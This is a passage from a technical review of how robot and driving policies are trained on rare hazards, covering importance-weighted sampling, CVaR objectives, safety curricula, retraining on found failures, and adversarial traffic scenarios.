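Engineers who know how often a hazard occurs still have to decide how often the robot should meet it in training. They can make the hazard more common so that the robot gets enough practice. If they also weight each run to correct for the altered odds, the robot learns from less noisy data and its objective stays the same. Without the weights, the objective changes, usually towards more caution, even though the reward formula hasn't changed.

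### Extra hazards with correcting weights

Policy gradient methods, a common kind of reinforcement learning, run the policy and then make actions more likely if they led to high rewards. Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, adapt them to simulators that can alter conditions the robot can't control, such as wind or friction. In simplified form, their update follows

gradient = average over runs of [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × sum over *t* of *R*ₜ × ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

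where *p*(*x*) is the scenario's natural probability and *q*(*x*) its probability in training. *R*ₜ is the reward collected from step *t* onwards, and π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability that the policy takes action *a*ₜ in situation *s*ₜ. The last factor is the change in the policy's parameters that makes that action more likely. The ratio in square brackets is the same weight that importance sampling uses to estimate failure rates, and it keeps the average gradient equal to the one at natural odds.

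In the earlier case where a collision carries a penalty of 100,000, slowing down is the right choice because the fast approach averages −12 and the slow one −6. Over 1,000 fast passes at natural odds, the average has a standard error of about 32, far larger than the difference of 6 the robot needs to detect. If the person instead appears on 10% of passes, each of those passes has a weight of 0.001 and each ordinary pass a weight of about 1.11. The expected average is still −12, but the standard error falls to about 0.9.

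With the original collision penalty of 1,000, the weights restore the earlier averages of −2.1 and −6, so the robot still learns to hurry. Correct weights make training more efficient, but they can't teach the robot to be cautious when the reward favors hurrying.

OFFER also adjusts *q* during training to make the gradient less noisy, which shifts the simulator towards the rare events that matter most for the current policy. Ciosek and Whiteson prove that, under certain assumptions, the policy converges to a local optimum for the natural odds. A poor choice of *q* only slows convergence, as long as *q* leaves no event out. In *FIRE*, Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result for a system that places backup copies of mobile users' services in case a server fails. Their basic algorithm trains on extra failures and still converges to the best policy for the true failure rate.

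Weights can become extreme when a scenario has many random parts. Liu and Feng note that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Clipping the weights is a sensible precaution. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) keeps them between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability. At the corner, the same limits would raise the weight of each hazardous pass from 0.001 to 0.2. The fast approach would then score about −22 and the slow one about −6.1, so the robot would learn to slow down because of the clipping, which was not intended to change how it treats risk.

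### Extra hazards without weights

If engineers put a person on 10% of passes and use no weights, the fast approach scores −102 and the slow one −6, so the robot learns to slow down. Keeping the natural odds and raising the collision penalty from 1,000 to 1 million would give the same scores. Without weights, the break-even rate of 1 pass in 250, or 0.4%, applies to the passes in training. At the natural rate, the two approaches would break even with a collision penalty of 40,000.

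The hazard's frequency in training now acts as a hidden collision penalty. The robot would hurry if people appeared on 0.3% of passes but slow down if they appeared on 0.5%. The engineers may want a slower robot, but they may have chosen the frequency only to speed up learning. Shi and colleagues had to choose how often their walking robot should meet its adversary, since they had no natural rate to correct to.

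Unweighted hazards don't distort every decision. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, write the value of a policy π, given everything the robot has observed so far (τ), as

value(π | τ) = sum over θ of *P*(θ | τ) × value(π | τ, θ)

where θ is a condition such as whether someone is behind the corner. If the observations settle what θ is, its original frequency drops out of the formula. With a mirror that showed anyone approaching, the robot could slow down for people and hurry otherwise. It would learn this policy whether people appeared on 10% of passes or on one in 10,000, given enough practice. Without the mirror, it has to choose its speed from the odds, and unweighted training teaches it the wrong odds.

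The researchers tested this on a simulated racing car that steers by camera and can't see black ice. The car can neither accelerate nor brake on an icy section. Under the natural distribution, one section in 16 is icy on average. Their method, SAMPLR, trains more often on tracks where the car has most to learn, but corrects the outcomes to reflect the natural odds of ice. At every step, a second simulator copies the car's physical state and resamples which sections are icy, based on those odds and what the car has observed so far. It then carries out the car's action, and the policy learns from the result.

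| Training method | Score at natural ice rate | Score with 40% ice | Score with 60% ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tracks | 581 | 95 | −76 |
| Selected tracks and ice, no correction | 543 | 43 | −115 |
| Selected tracks, ice always at natural rate | 618 | 75 | −79 |
| SAMPLR | 616 | 195 | −1 |

SAMPLR performed best on heavy ice and lost almost no performance at the natural rate. The uncorrected method did worst in every column, but probably not because it was too cautious. It selected tracks by estimated regret, which tends to be larger where the possible returns are larger, so the car saw less ice than it would have under random selection. Automatic selection without a correction can therefore make hazards too rare in training as well as too common.

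SAMPLR requires the natural odds of each hazard and a simulator that can reset to any state. It would also help less at the blind corner than on the ice. The robot would get plenty of practice braking for a person in view, but it would still learn its approach speed for a corner where a person appears once in 10,000 passes.

Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018), in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, leave the weights out of each policy update but score the updated policy using the true probabilities of the hazards. In one example, a robot misjudges its own position and is closer to an obstacle than it believes. The method picks a training distribution for such errors, updates the policy, and scores it across the possible errors. Bayesian optimisation then uses the scores to pick the next training distribution. In the corner example, with a collision penalty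 of 1,000, training at a hazard rate that made the robot slow down would lower its score from −2.1 to −6, so the search would move away from that rate. Scoring becomes impractical when many conditions vary, because it has to cover all their combinations.

### Stating how much risk to avoid

Engineers who want a more careful robot can instead change the objective explicitly, to one such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of runs. A smaller α puts more emphasis on rare disasters, and α = 100% gives the ordinary average.

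Take 10,000 fast passes at the natural rate and α = 1%. The worst 100 passes consist of one collision, which scores −1,002, and 99 uneventful passes at −2 each. Their average is −12. Every slow pass scores −6, so slowing down wins. For any α of at least 1 in 10,000, the fast approach has

CVaR = −2 − 0.1/α

which equals −6 at α = 2.5%. The robot should slow down if α is below 2.5% and hurry if it is above.

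| Objective at the blind corner | Fast | Slow | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average at the natural rate | −2.1 | −6 | Fast |
| Average with 10% hazards, weighted | −2.1 | −6 | Fast |
| Average with 10% hazards, unweighted | −102 | −6 | Slow |
| Average at the natural rate, collision costs 40,000 | −6 | −6 | Equal |
| Worst 2.5% of passes at the natural rate | −6 | −6 | Equal |
| Worst 1% of passes at the natural rate | −12 | −6 | Slow |

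CVaR still depends on the hazard rate. If a person stepped out on one pass in 2,000, the switch would come at α = 12.5%. CVaR also depends on the collision cost, so engineers who choose α still have to decide how bad a collision is.

### Why CVaR training wastes runs

The standard way to train for CVaR is to collect a batch of runs, keep the worst fraction α, and make the actions in those runs less likely. The size of each change depends on how far the run's return fell below the cutoff for that fraction. At α = 5%, this method discards 95% of the runs.

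The discarded runs can include the behaviour the robot needs to learn. Suppose the robot at the corner trains for α = 1% in batches of 400 passes, so that each update uses only the worst four. In 96% of batches nobody steps out, and the worst passes are the slow ones, which score −6 instead of −2. If the robot slowed down on one to three passes in such a batch, the update makes slowing less likely. If it slowed down on four or more, all four passes used in the update score −6, so none falls below the threshold and the update is zero.

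Greenberg and colleagues call the neglect of good runs "blindness to success". They demonstrated it in a maze with a short route past a guard post and a longer, safe route. A guard was present in 20% of runs and deducted 32 points on average, twice the reward for reaching the goal. The short route had the better average score, but the long route had the better CVaR at α = 5%. During standard CVaR training, the program took the long route in up to half of its runs, but none of those runs was among the worst 5%. In most updates, the program had wandered in all of the worst runs until it reached the maximum time penalty, so those runs had the same score and it learned nothing from them.

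Their remedy starts training on all the runs and gradually narrows to the worst 5%, so the program can learn from successes. It also uses a sampler, based on the cross-entropy method, that makes guards more common and their penalties larger, with clipped weights to correct for the change. With the gradual narrowing alone, the program learned the short route because it was not risk-averse enough early in training. With the sampler alone, it did not learn from successes. The program learned the long route only with both. Greenberg and colleagues also prove that a sampler that drew exactly the worst 5% of cases would cut the variance of the gradient at least twentyfold, which would make up for the discarded runs.

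In a second test, a simulated car had to follow an erratic driver closely for 30 seconds. Every 1.5 seconds, the driver had a 0.2% chance of braking hard. The combined method reduced the penalty over the worst 1% of runs by 28% compared with the baselines. Because its training objective rewarded caution, the car kept a longer distance, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare accidents that a policy trained for average performance had.

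Later methods try to use every run without controlling the hazards. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) keep all the runs but count any return above a cap as equal to the cap. They prove that this gives the best CVaR policy if the cap equals that policy's threshold for the worst fraction α. At the corner with α = 1%, the best policy is to go slowly and the cap is −6. An uneventful fast pass also counts as −6, so saving time does not raise the return, and the rare collision lowers the fast average to −6.1. The robot still has to meet the person to discover that difference of 0.1. In practice the right cap is unknown, so the method estimates it from earlier batches. It also sets a minimum cap slightly above the score of a policy that does nothing, since a useful policy should beat that score.

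*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a second training signal based on quantiles, the returns that mark off the worst 1%, 2% and so on. CVaR is the average of these quantiles up to α, so the addition doesn't change the objective. But an algorithm can learn quantiles step by step from all runs, including the good ones. In a simulated landing task, both halves of the ground gave the same average reward, but the reward on one half was highly variable. Only the new method learned to land on the predictable half almost every time. Return capping reached high average returns but didn't consistently avoid the variable rewards.

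Those tests used α of 10% or 20%, and the program encountered the random reward every time it entered the risky area. The tests show that the method makes better use of its data, but not whether it can learn about a hazard that appears once in 10,000 runs. Luo and Delage suggest combining their method with Greenberg and colleagues' sampler, which could supply the missing hazards if the simulator allows control over them.

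### Predictive Safety Curricula

A curriculum sets which conditions a robot practises and when. Curricula for legged robots are usually based on difficulty or progress, so they can give too little practice on terrain that the robot nearly always crosses but sometimes crosses dangerously. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) choose conditions by predicted danger instead. They work at ANYbotics, which makes the ANYmal robots.

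The method trains a separate neural network, the safety critic, to predict the safety cost that the robot will accumulate from its current state. The cost rises when the body tilts more than 60°, when a leg folds too close to the body, and when a thigh or lower leg touches something. Later costs count less, so most of the weight falls on the next few seconds. The critic predicts 32 quantiles of the future cost, and the method averages the two highest. It uses this average, a CVaR of the predicted cost, only to choose what the robot practises.

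The choice of training conditions then works as follows:

1. Average the danger predictions over each run.
2. Average the latest runs for each combination of terrain type, difficulty and commanded movement.
3. Choose 30% of new conditions evenly among those available, and the rest by a priority score. Predicted danger makes up 70% of that score, and the remainder favours conditions that the robot has not practised recently or often.
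4. Store random events from earlier runs, such as a change in friction or a push, and replay the more dangerous ones more often.

The method keeps the same reward and learning rule but does not use weights to correct for the extra hazards, so it changes the average reward that training maximises. Extra practice on terrain that the robot can sense should do little harm to its performance elsewhere, but extra practice on slippery surfaces that look normal could make it more hesitant on ordinary ground.

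In simulation, the researchers compared the method with a learning-progress curriculum, which favours conditions where the robot's return is improving. Across six test conditions and six training seeds (repeats of training with different random numbers), the method succeeded in 93.1% of runs, about 0.8 percentage points more than the curriculum. A version that ranked conditions by average predicted cost instead of the worst predictions succeeded in 90.4%, less than the learning-progress curriculum. Results varied enough between seeds that the researchers do not credit the worst-case ranking alone for the gain. In the 10% of states the critic rated most dangerous, a body collision followed within two seconds 6.9 times as often as in the average state.

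The difference was much larger on hardware. ANYmal-D robots walked over a 25 cm high step at a commanded speed of 0.7 m/s. The team trained three policies with each curriculum, ran each policy over the step 100 times, and counted contacts from recordings.

| Average per 100 crossings | Standard terrain curriculum | Learning progress | Predictive Safety Curricula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossings with a shank collision | 25.7 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
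| Foot scuffs | 31.0 | 14.3 | 29.0 |

The new method had 63% fewer shank collisions than the learning-progress curriculum, and did better in all three seeds. It had 58% fewer than the standard curriculum. However, foot scuffs were twice as common as with learning progress. The safety cost did not include foot contacts, so the robot may have shifted some contact from its shanks to its feet.

The team also tested a stair-climbing policy over 50 trips up and down. The standard policy hit a shank on 33 trips and the new one on none, at nearly the same average speed. The robot seems to have learned to place its legs better, which is more a gain in skill than in caution. In both hardware tests, the older policies collided on at least a quarter of their runs, so the tests don't show how well the method would find a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 runs. On the stairs, 50 trips without a collision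 are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 6%.

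## Retraining robot policies on the failures found

Extra practice on a hazard helps only if the robot can find a better way to act, and a failed run doesn't show what that is. When the fast robot hits a person at the blind corner, the recording contains the 2 seconds of actions that led to the collision but not the slower approach that would have avoided it, so engineers have to get the correct behaviour from somewhere else.

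### Four sources of correct behaviour

Shi and colleagues retrained their walking robot with reinforcement learning, which finds a successful behavior by trial and error in the failed scenario. It needs no examples, but some runs must earn more reward than others. If a completed task earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a policy that fails every time learns nothing.

Engineers can also train the policy to copy its own rare successes. The update then maximises

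sum over runs of success(run) × sum over *t* of log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

where success(run) is 1 or 0, so the failed runs drop out. It matters which runs go in. At natural odds, 9,999 of every 10,000 fast passes at the corner count as successes, and copying them teaches the robot to hurry. If a person steps out 0.6 m ahead in every run, only slow passes succeed. Either way, the policy can't learn a behaviour that it never shows.

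A planner or a person can supply the missing behaviour by giving the right action *a*\*(*s*) for each situation *s* that the policy gets into. Training maximises

sum over situations of log π(*a*\*(*s*) | *s*)

The training situations should come from the policy's own runs, because an expert working alone seldom gets into the awkward positions that the policy's mistakes produce. This approach is called dataset aggregation (DAgger). If people supply the correct actions, their work grows with the number of failures. A planner in a simulator can supply them with less human effort, but it may react to things that the robot can't sense.

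*F4R* compares several of these sources on a real robot arm. It starts from π0.5, a VLA model, and tests it on four tabletop tasks such as stacking bowls. Each task had 20 trials in ordinary conditions and 20 in conditions that had caused failures.

| Training | Success in ordinary conditions | Success in failure conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting policy | 62.5% | 26.25% |
| Reinforcement learning in the rebuilt scenes | 76.25% | 32.5% |
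| An hour of human corrections | 91.25% | 71.25% |
| Adapted successes | 90% | 83.75% |
| Adapted successes, then reinforcement learning | 93.75% | 90% |

The adapted successes came from earlier successful real runs. Software shifted the movements in those runs to fit the new object positions, tried them in the rebuilt scene and kept those that worked, so a success in an easy scene could become an example for a hard one.

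Reinforcement learning alone barely improved the policy in the failure conditions, probably because the starting policy almost never succeeded there. It added 6 points once the policy had learned from the examples (a "warm start"). The comparison with human corrections is less conclusive because each method had an hour to prepare its data, and *F4R* spent most of that hour rebuilding reusable scenes. With more time, people might have closed the gap.

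### Turning one failure into many

Retraining on a single failure teaches a policy little about other failures. In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) trained an adversary to predict which changes to a scene would make a robot arm fail. They then fine-tuned a simulated lifting policy on different sets of failures. The tests covered 21 changes in colour, size and lighting.

| Failures used for fine-tuning | Accuracy | Training data |
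|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | none |
| One | 71.3% | 0.43 GB |
| Three | 75.4% | 1.29 GB |
| Five | 81.3% | 2.15 GB |
| Six | 64.8% | 2.58 GB |
| All | 85.5% | 9.00 GB |
| Those the adversary ranked highest | 92.8% | 1.29 GB |

With six failures, the policy did worse than before any fine-tuning. The table gives only one figure for each set, so the dip may be chance, or the sixth failure may have undone what the policy learned from the others. The last row suggests that the choice of failures matters more than their number, since the same amount of data gave 75.4% with one selection and 92.8% with another. But the data for all the failures takes up 21 times as much space as the data for one, which matches the 21 changes in the test, so the policy had probably trained on most of the conditions it was tested in.

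The system in *RoboCoEvo* makes many failures out of each one it observes:

1. An AI agent groups failures that stall at the same step for the same reason.
2. For each group, it writes a detector that finds such failures in recordings and a recovery program that finishes the failed step. The program must work from at least 70% of a separate set of failure states.
3. The agent moves the robot and the objects in the simulator to produce new versions of the failure.
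4. The recovery program runs from each version, and the successful runs become training examples.

The detector marks two kinds of starting point. A corrective state is the moment the failure first appears, and a preventive state is an earlier moment from which the robot could still have avoided it. At the blind corner, only an example that starts from a preventive state can teach the robot to slow down.

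The researchers tested the parts of the system on a simulated household robot that picks up rubbish. They scored each policy by the share of the task's goals it met over 40 runs.

| Added training data | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.633 |
| Ordinary successful runs | 0.642 |
| A separate recovery program for each failure | 0.267 |
| Separate programs, with altered copies of each failure | 0.483 |
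| One program for each group of failures | 0.758 |
| One program for each group, with altered copies | 0.84 |

Correcting each failure separately more than halved the score. The researchers think this is because the robot can reach the same point with many combinations of arm, trunk and wheel movements. Independently written programs used different combinations, so the policy had no consistent behaviour to learn. A set of corrections can therefore be bad training data even if each one works. Altering the failures also cut simulation time from 147 to 36 GPU-hours, because the system needed fewer new failures.

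After two rounds, success rose from 79% to 93% on 50 two-armed tasks, from 79% to 91% on ten kitchen tasks, and from 23% to 34% on six long household tasks. Much of the gain came from recovering after a mistake, which helps when a robot has dropped a cup but can't undo the harm when it has hit somebody. On the two-armed tasks, the policy recovered unaided from 18% of targeted failures before the first round and 54% after it. On the household tasks, the targeted failures were almost as common as before, falling from 73% of runs to 69%.

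### Ordinary data and repeated rounds

A policy that trains only on corrections can lose skills it already had. In *F4R*, leaving the original demonstrations out of retraining lowered success by 8.75 points in ordinary conditions and 3.75 in failure conditions. *RoboCoEvo* uses equal parts of ordinary demonstrations and corrections, while adversarial runs made up only 5% of Shi and colleagues' retraining.

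The mix of ordinary data and corrections matters most when the two show different actions for the same situation. Before the blind corner, the robot sees an empty corridor whether or not somebody is about to step out. Suppose half the examples there show 1.5 m/s and half show 0.5 m/s. A policy that predicts the average drives at 1.0 m/s and needs 0.53 m to stop, so it halts 7 cm short of a person at 0.6 m and breaks the 0.3 m rule. To keep the rule, it must drive at about 0.69 m/s or less, which requires about 81% of the examples to be slow. A policy that picks one of the two speeds at random would drive at 1.5 m/s on half its passes. As with unweighted hazards in reinforcement learning, the mix sets the level of caution, although the engineers may have chosen it only to prevent forgetting.

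The studies differ on whether to train once or in rounds. Sagar and colleagues got better results from one combined batch than from adapting to one subset of failures after another. All their failures came from the original policy, so splitting them up mainly gave the policy more chances to forget. Later rounds in the other two systems address the failures that the retrained policy still has, which differ from the original policy's. In *RoboCoEvo*, the first detectors correctly identified the type of failure in at least 94% of the original policy's failed runs, but in only 54% to 72% of the retrained policy's failed runs until the agent revised them.

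Later rounds tend to add less. Over three rounds of *F4R*, success at stacking bowls under failure conditions rose from 30% to 80%, then 90%, then 95%. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so the last gain is one extra success. On a fruit-picking task, success rose from 40% to 100% in the first round and stayed there for two more.

### One agent attacks and another repairs

Some robots run a program written by a language model instead of a trained neural network. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in such programs. The first agent reads the program and the records of its runs, looks for a step likely to fail, and changes the scene to trigger that failure. For example, if the program locates an object only at the start, the agent may move the object halfway through. The second agent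 then rewrites the program.

The new version replaces the old one only if it succeeds more often in the new scene and at least as often in every earlier scene. Engineers who retrain a neural network could apply the same test by saving the scenes in which past versions failed.

The attacking agent sees a score for each of its earlier scenes:

score = (1 − *s*₀) × max(0, *s*₁ − *s*₀)

where *s*₀ is the program's success rate in the scene before the repair and *s*₁ is its rate two cycles later. A scene that goes from 0% to 80% scores 0.8, and one that goes from 50% to 100% scores 0.25. An impossible scene scores nothing, which discourages the agent from proposing failures that no program could avoid.

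The researchers refined programs for 40 simulated tasks and tested them on altered scenes that neither agent had seen. With the attacking agent, average success rose by 13.7 to 19.9 percentage points across four program-writing systems. On 12 of the tasks, they also compared ways of choosing the practice scenes. Random scenes lowered success by 0.3 points, an attacker that saw the run records but not the code raised it by 2.5 points, and the full attacker, which also saw the code, raised it by 14.8 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from reading the program's code, and neural networks have no comparable code.

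The improvement carried over to a real robot arm that puts a can in a box. In 20 trials per condition, successes rose from 8 to 20 in the original scene, from 0 to 14 with the can hidden from one camera, and from 0 to 20 with the box moving.

### Adding the failed runs themselves

All the systems above use failures to decide where the robot should practise, and then train it on behaviour that works. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried training on the failed runs as well. Each of its simulated tasks contains a hidden trap, such as a transparent lid on the box where the robot has to put a cube. It fine-tuned two VLA models on a mixture of successful and failed runs, and added each run's outcome to its instruction so that the models might learn to tell good behaviour from bad. At test time, the instruction always specified success.

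The table shows how many of 31 held-out versions of the tasks each model solved within three attempts.

| Model | Trained on successes | Trained on successes and labelled failures |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 30,000 training steps | 5 | 3 |
| π0.5, 50,000 training steps | 7 | 2 |
| DM0.5-MEM | 6 | 1 |

The counts are small, and one first-attempt result rose from two solved to three. But in all three comparisons, the model trained on the mixture also solved fewer of the 62 versions used in training, falling from 14 to 5, 13 to 10 and 14 to 6. The amount of training was fixed, so every failed run replaced a successful one. Xie and colleagues do not separate the effect of having fewer successful runs from any harm done by the failed actions. Their result suggests that labelling a run as a failure is a poor substitute for correcting it, but it doesn't contradict *F4R* or *RoboCoEvo*, where the failed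 run supplies the scenario and the actions come from another source.

### Training against harm

The experiments so far count completed tasks, but a robot can complete a task while doing damage. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) studied robots that follow conversational directions through buildings and found that the usual success measures are a poor guide to collisions. Tests commonly let the simulated robot slide along whatever it hits, which can hide how the collision affects its progress. When obstacles blocked the robot instead, a simple guard that prevented risky forward moves cut the steps spent in collision by 62% to 98% and raised success by 7 to 29 points, without retraining.

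Robot arms cause other kinds of damage. In one run in *RedVLA* (2026), a search for physical harm by VLA models, an arm told to open a drawer kept pushing against another drawer with more than 100 newtons. In another run, a robot told to turn on a stove and put a coffee pot on it placed a book on the burner.

SafeVLA, a training method from 2025, treats harm separately from the task. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes how it designs safety rules, deliberately elicits behaviour that breaks them, and turns the violations into costs. Training then solves

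maximise the average total reward, subject to average total cost *j* ≤ *d*ⱼ for every safety rule *j*

where *d*ⱼ is the cost allowed under that rule. The indoor checks cover corners, blind spots, fragile objects and dangerous equipment, among other things. What SafeVLA measures is therefore accumulated safety cost alongside task success, which is closer to harm than a success rate but still depends on what the rules include.

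A common way to solve such a problem is to maximise reward − λ × cost, raising λ while the cost exceeds its limit. Suppose the robot at the corner loses 1 point per second, each collision adds 1 to the cost, and the limit is one collision in 100,000 passes. A robot that always goes fast collides ten times as often as the limit allows. Slowing down becomes the better choice once λ passes 40,000, the same break-even collision penalty as before. The engineers then have to state how many collisions they will accept instead of guessing the penalty.

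The limit applies only to the average, so the robot could also meet it by going fast on one pass in ten. How strict the limit is also depends on the training scenarios. If people appear on 10% of training passes and no weights correct for this, the same limit allows a fast approach on only one pass in 10,000. Training on scenarios chosen to elicit unsafe behaviour can therefore make a cost limit much stricter than it looks.

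In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) argue that penalising unsafe behaviour throughout training either leaves some violations or makes the policy too conservative. Their method trains a second network to estimate whether the robot can stay safe from its current situation. If it can, the policy learns only from the task reward, and otherwise it learns only to get back to safety. Averaged over five navigation and robot-arm environments, the safety cost was 57% lower than with SafeVLA and the success rate was 13 points higher.

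That design may not help at the blind corner. The second network's training rule averages over what could happen next, so a person who appears once in 10,000 passes would hardly change its estimate. The network would probably rate the fast approach as safe, and the policy would learn to hurry unless the person appeared more often in training.

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains policies inside a learned world model under a cost limit. This avoids dangerous trials on real hardware, but such models tend to predict better outcomes than really occur, so the estimated cost may be too low.

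*Learning of Robot Safety Policies via Adversarial Synthetic Scenarios* (Dorofeev, Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) proposes a game between two teams. The red team, which can be a person or an AI agent, looks for events in a simulated copy of a home that end in damage or injury. For example, it might combine a slippery table with someone bumping into it. The blue team then adds or adjusts safety rules to prevent the event, and the red team tries to get around them. The game ends after a set time or when the red team finds nothing new.

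The researchers have not yet tested the game. Their one experiment trained a classifier on simulated video to recognise when a can stands too close to the edge of a table. Its warnings were correct 99% of the time, but it missed 31% of the unsafe frames. They expect the red team to supply more of the borderline cases that the classifier missed. The experiment involved no robot policy, so it provides no evidence that the game would make a robot less harmful.

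## Adversarial training scenarios in automated driving

Researchers have trained on hazards found by search for longer in driving than in other areas of robotics. Driving studies also tend to count collisions, which are a more direct measure of harm than failed tasks. The methods in this section use dangerous traffic to train a car, whereas dense reinforcement learning, described earlier, made simulated traffic dangerous to test one.

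### Closed-loop Adversarial Training

The early example that later work most often compares itself with is Closed-loop Adversarial Training, or CAT. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, start from nine-second recordings of real traffic, each with one other vehicle marked as relevant to the car in training. CAT keeps the first second as recorded and then gives that vehicle a new path:

1. A motion predictor trained on recorded traffic proposes 32 paths for the vehicle, each with a probability.
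2. CAT compares each path with the routes the car took on its last five runs of the scene, and notes whether and when the two would collide.
3. It picks the path with the highest score.
4. The car drives the altered scene and learns from it, and its new route replaces the oldest of the five.

The score is

score = *P*(path) × sum over the last five runs of *P*(run) × 0.99^*k*

where *k* is the time step of the collision, and a run without a collision adds nothing. The factor 0.99^*k* gives later collisions less weight because predictions get worse further ahead.

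Suppose the five runs are equally likely and the collisions happen early enough that their timing can be ignored. A path with a probability of 0.3 that hits the car in one of the five runs scores 0.06. A path with a probability of 0.1 that hits it in four runs scores 0.08, so CAT picks the second path. Once the car has learned to give way and the second path hits it in only one run, that path's score falls to 0.02 and CAT switches to the first.

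CAT only compares paths on a map, so it takes about 3 seconds to alter a scene. STRIVE optimises each scene separately, which takes about 150 seconds, and it was no better at making a trained policy crash (66% of scenes, compared with 69% for CAT). At STRIVE's speed, altering a thousand scenes would take about 42 hours.

Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 400 scenes in the MetaDrive simulator and tested them on 100 others, first with the recorded traffic and then with CAT attacking each policy.

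| Training traffic | Crashes, recorded traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic | Crashes, CAT's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% |
| Attacks from hand-written rules | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% |
| Attacks prepared before training | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% |
| Attacks updated during training (CAT) | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% |

The results in recorded traffic are the stronger evidence, because the last column tests the policies on the kind of attack CAT trains against. Zhang and colleagues say the rule-based attacks, which steer the other vehicle through points on the car's own route, make the policy too conservative. CAT alters the traffic in every training run, yet its policy completed about as much of the route as one trained on recordings. One likely reason is that the car's sensors usually detect the other vehicle approaching, so the car can learn to react to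 it without slowing everywhere.

The reward in these experiments barely penalises a crash. By default, hitting another vehicle subtracts 1 point, the same amount the car gains for one metre of progress. If a collision ends the run, as the team's analysis assumes, the car mainly loses the reward for the distance it had left to cover. This gives a policy little incentive to reduce the force of a collision near the end of its route.

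Even the best policy crashed in more than one run in eight, so the experiment is about common failures rather than hazards that occur once in 10,000 runs. All the attackers were vehicles, not pedestrians or cyclists.

### Rebuilding the scenes where a car fails

CAT's policies sense the road through simulated laser readings, but many newer driving policies work from camera images. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* points out that many generated attacks come without the images a video model would need to learn from them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Engine*, supply the images by rebuilding real scenes:

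1. They train a policy to imitate recorded driving, then let it plan a path through each recording. Scenes where the planned path hits something or leaves the road go into the training set.
2. They rebuild each scene from camera and laser data as a cloud of small coloured blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. The simulator can then render it from any viewpoint and move vehicles separately.
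3. A model of traffic behaviour generates up to hundreds of variations of the scene, and the team can steer it towards near-collisions.
4. The policy trains by reinforcement on these variations, mixed with ordinary recordings. Training concentrates on the moments when it fails or nearly fails.

To keep the policy from forgetting how to drive normally, step 4 also penalises it for drifting from the original. In general form, such training maximises

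average reward − β × KL(new policy, original policy)

where KL measures how far the new policy's choices depart from the original's. The penalty also limits how cautious the policy can become. Take the blind corner with a collision penalty of 100,000, where the fast approach averages −12 and the slow one −6, and suppose the original policy slows on 1% of passes. The best policy under this formula chooses each approach in proportion to its original probability times exp(reward/β). With β = 1, the robot slows on 80% of passes, and with β = 2 on only 17%, although slowing is always the better choice. Engineers who raise β to protect ordinary driving may therefore undo some of the caution they were training for.

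*World Engine* reports that this training did more to improve driving in rare, dangerous scenes on a public benchmark than doubling the original training data did. The team extrapolates that matching the improvement would take roughly ten times as much ordinary data. A run counts as a success if the car avoids collisions and stays on the road for four seconds, which it could often do by braking. The researchers also applied the method to a production system trained on more than 80,000 hours of driving. Its collision rate fell by up to 45.5% across more than 10,000 simulated scenarios.

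A much smaller set of scenes can also help if each one includes a safe escape path. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) found attacks on two driving policies by using gradients through a simplified copy of each policy's planner. They kept 50 scenes per policy, paired each attack with an escape path, and trained the policy to copy it. The collision rate on a separate benchmark fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for one policy and from 37.5% to 19.2% for the other, and ordinary driving changed little. Before the training, the second policy had reliably detected the hazard in 95.9% of its collisions but still planned badly, so better detection would have prevented few of them.

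### Explaining a failure before generating more

Two collisions can look alike and have different causes. One car may notice an oncoming vehicle too late, while another notices it in time and hesitates. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, try to identify the cause before creating new scenarios. For every camera frame, their system SPHINX estimates which parts of the image influenced the policy, how uncertain its controls were and how abruptly they changed. It then combines three of these signals:

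priority = *a* × (share of influence from irrelevant parts of the image) + *b* × uncertainty + *c* × change in controls

In SPHINX, a vision-language model examines the highest-priority stretches of driving and writes a diagnosis, such as "hesitant". A language model turns the diagnosis into new scenarios. SPHINX rejects or repairs scenarios that the simulator can't run, that break the laws of physics, or that make a crash unavoidable because the surrounding traffic breaks the rules of the road.

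In one case, a policy facing a vehicle driving the wrong way kept applying the throttle until the last frame examined, when it braked fully. After retraining, it released the throttle and braked at about 40% of full strength while the other vehicle was farther away.

Training with SPHINX raised average success rates from 22–37% to 86–93% across four driving models and five kinds of dangerous scene. Two methods that let language models write scenarios without SPHINX's diagnosis reached 42–54% and 58–70%. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the test scenarios came from the methods being compared, including SPHINX. Do and colleagues also don't test SPHINX without the diagnosis, so the gain could come from other parts of the system. They give no results for ordinary driving.

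### An adversary that learns from comparisons

CAT's motion predictor stays the same throughout training. As the car improves, the paths that could still make it fail become so unlikely that the predictor rarely generates them. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) therefore introduces ADV-0, a method that trains the predictor as well as the car.

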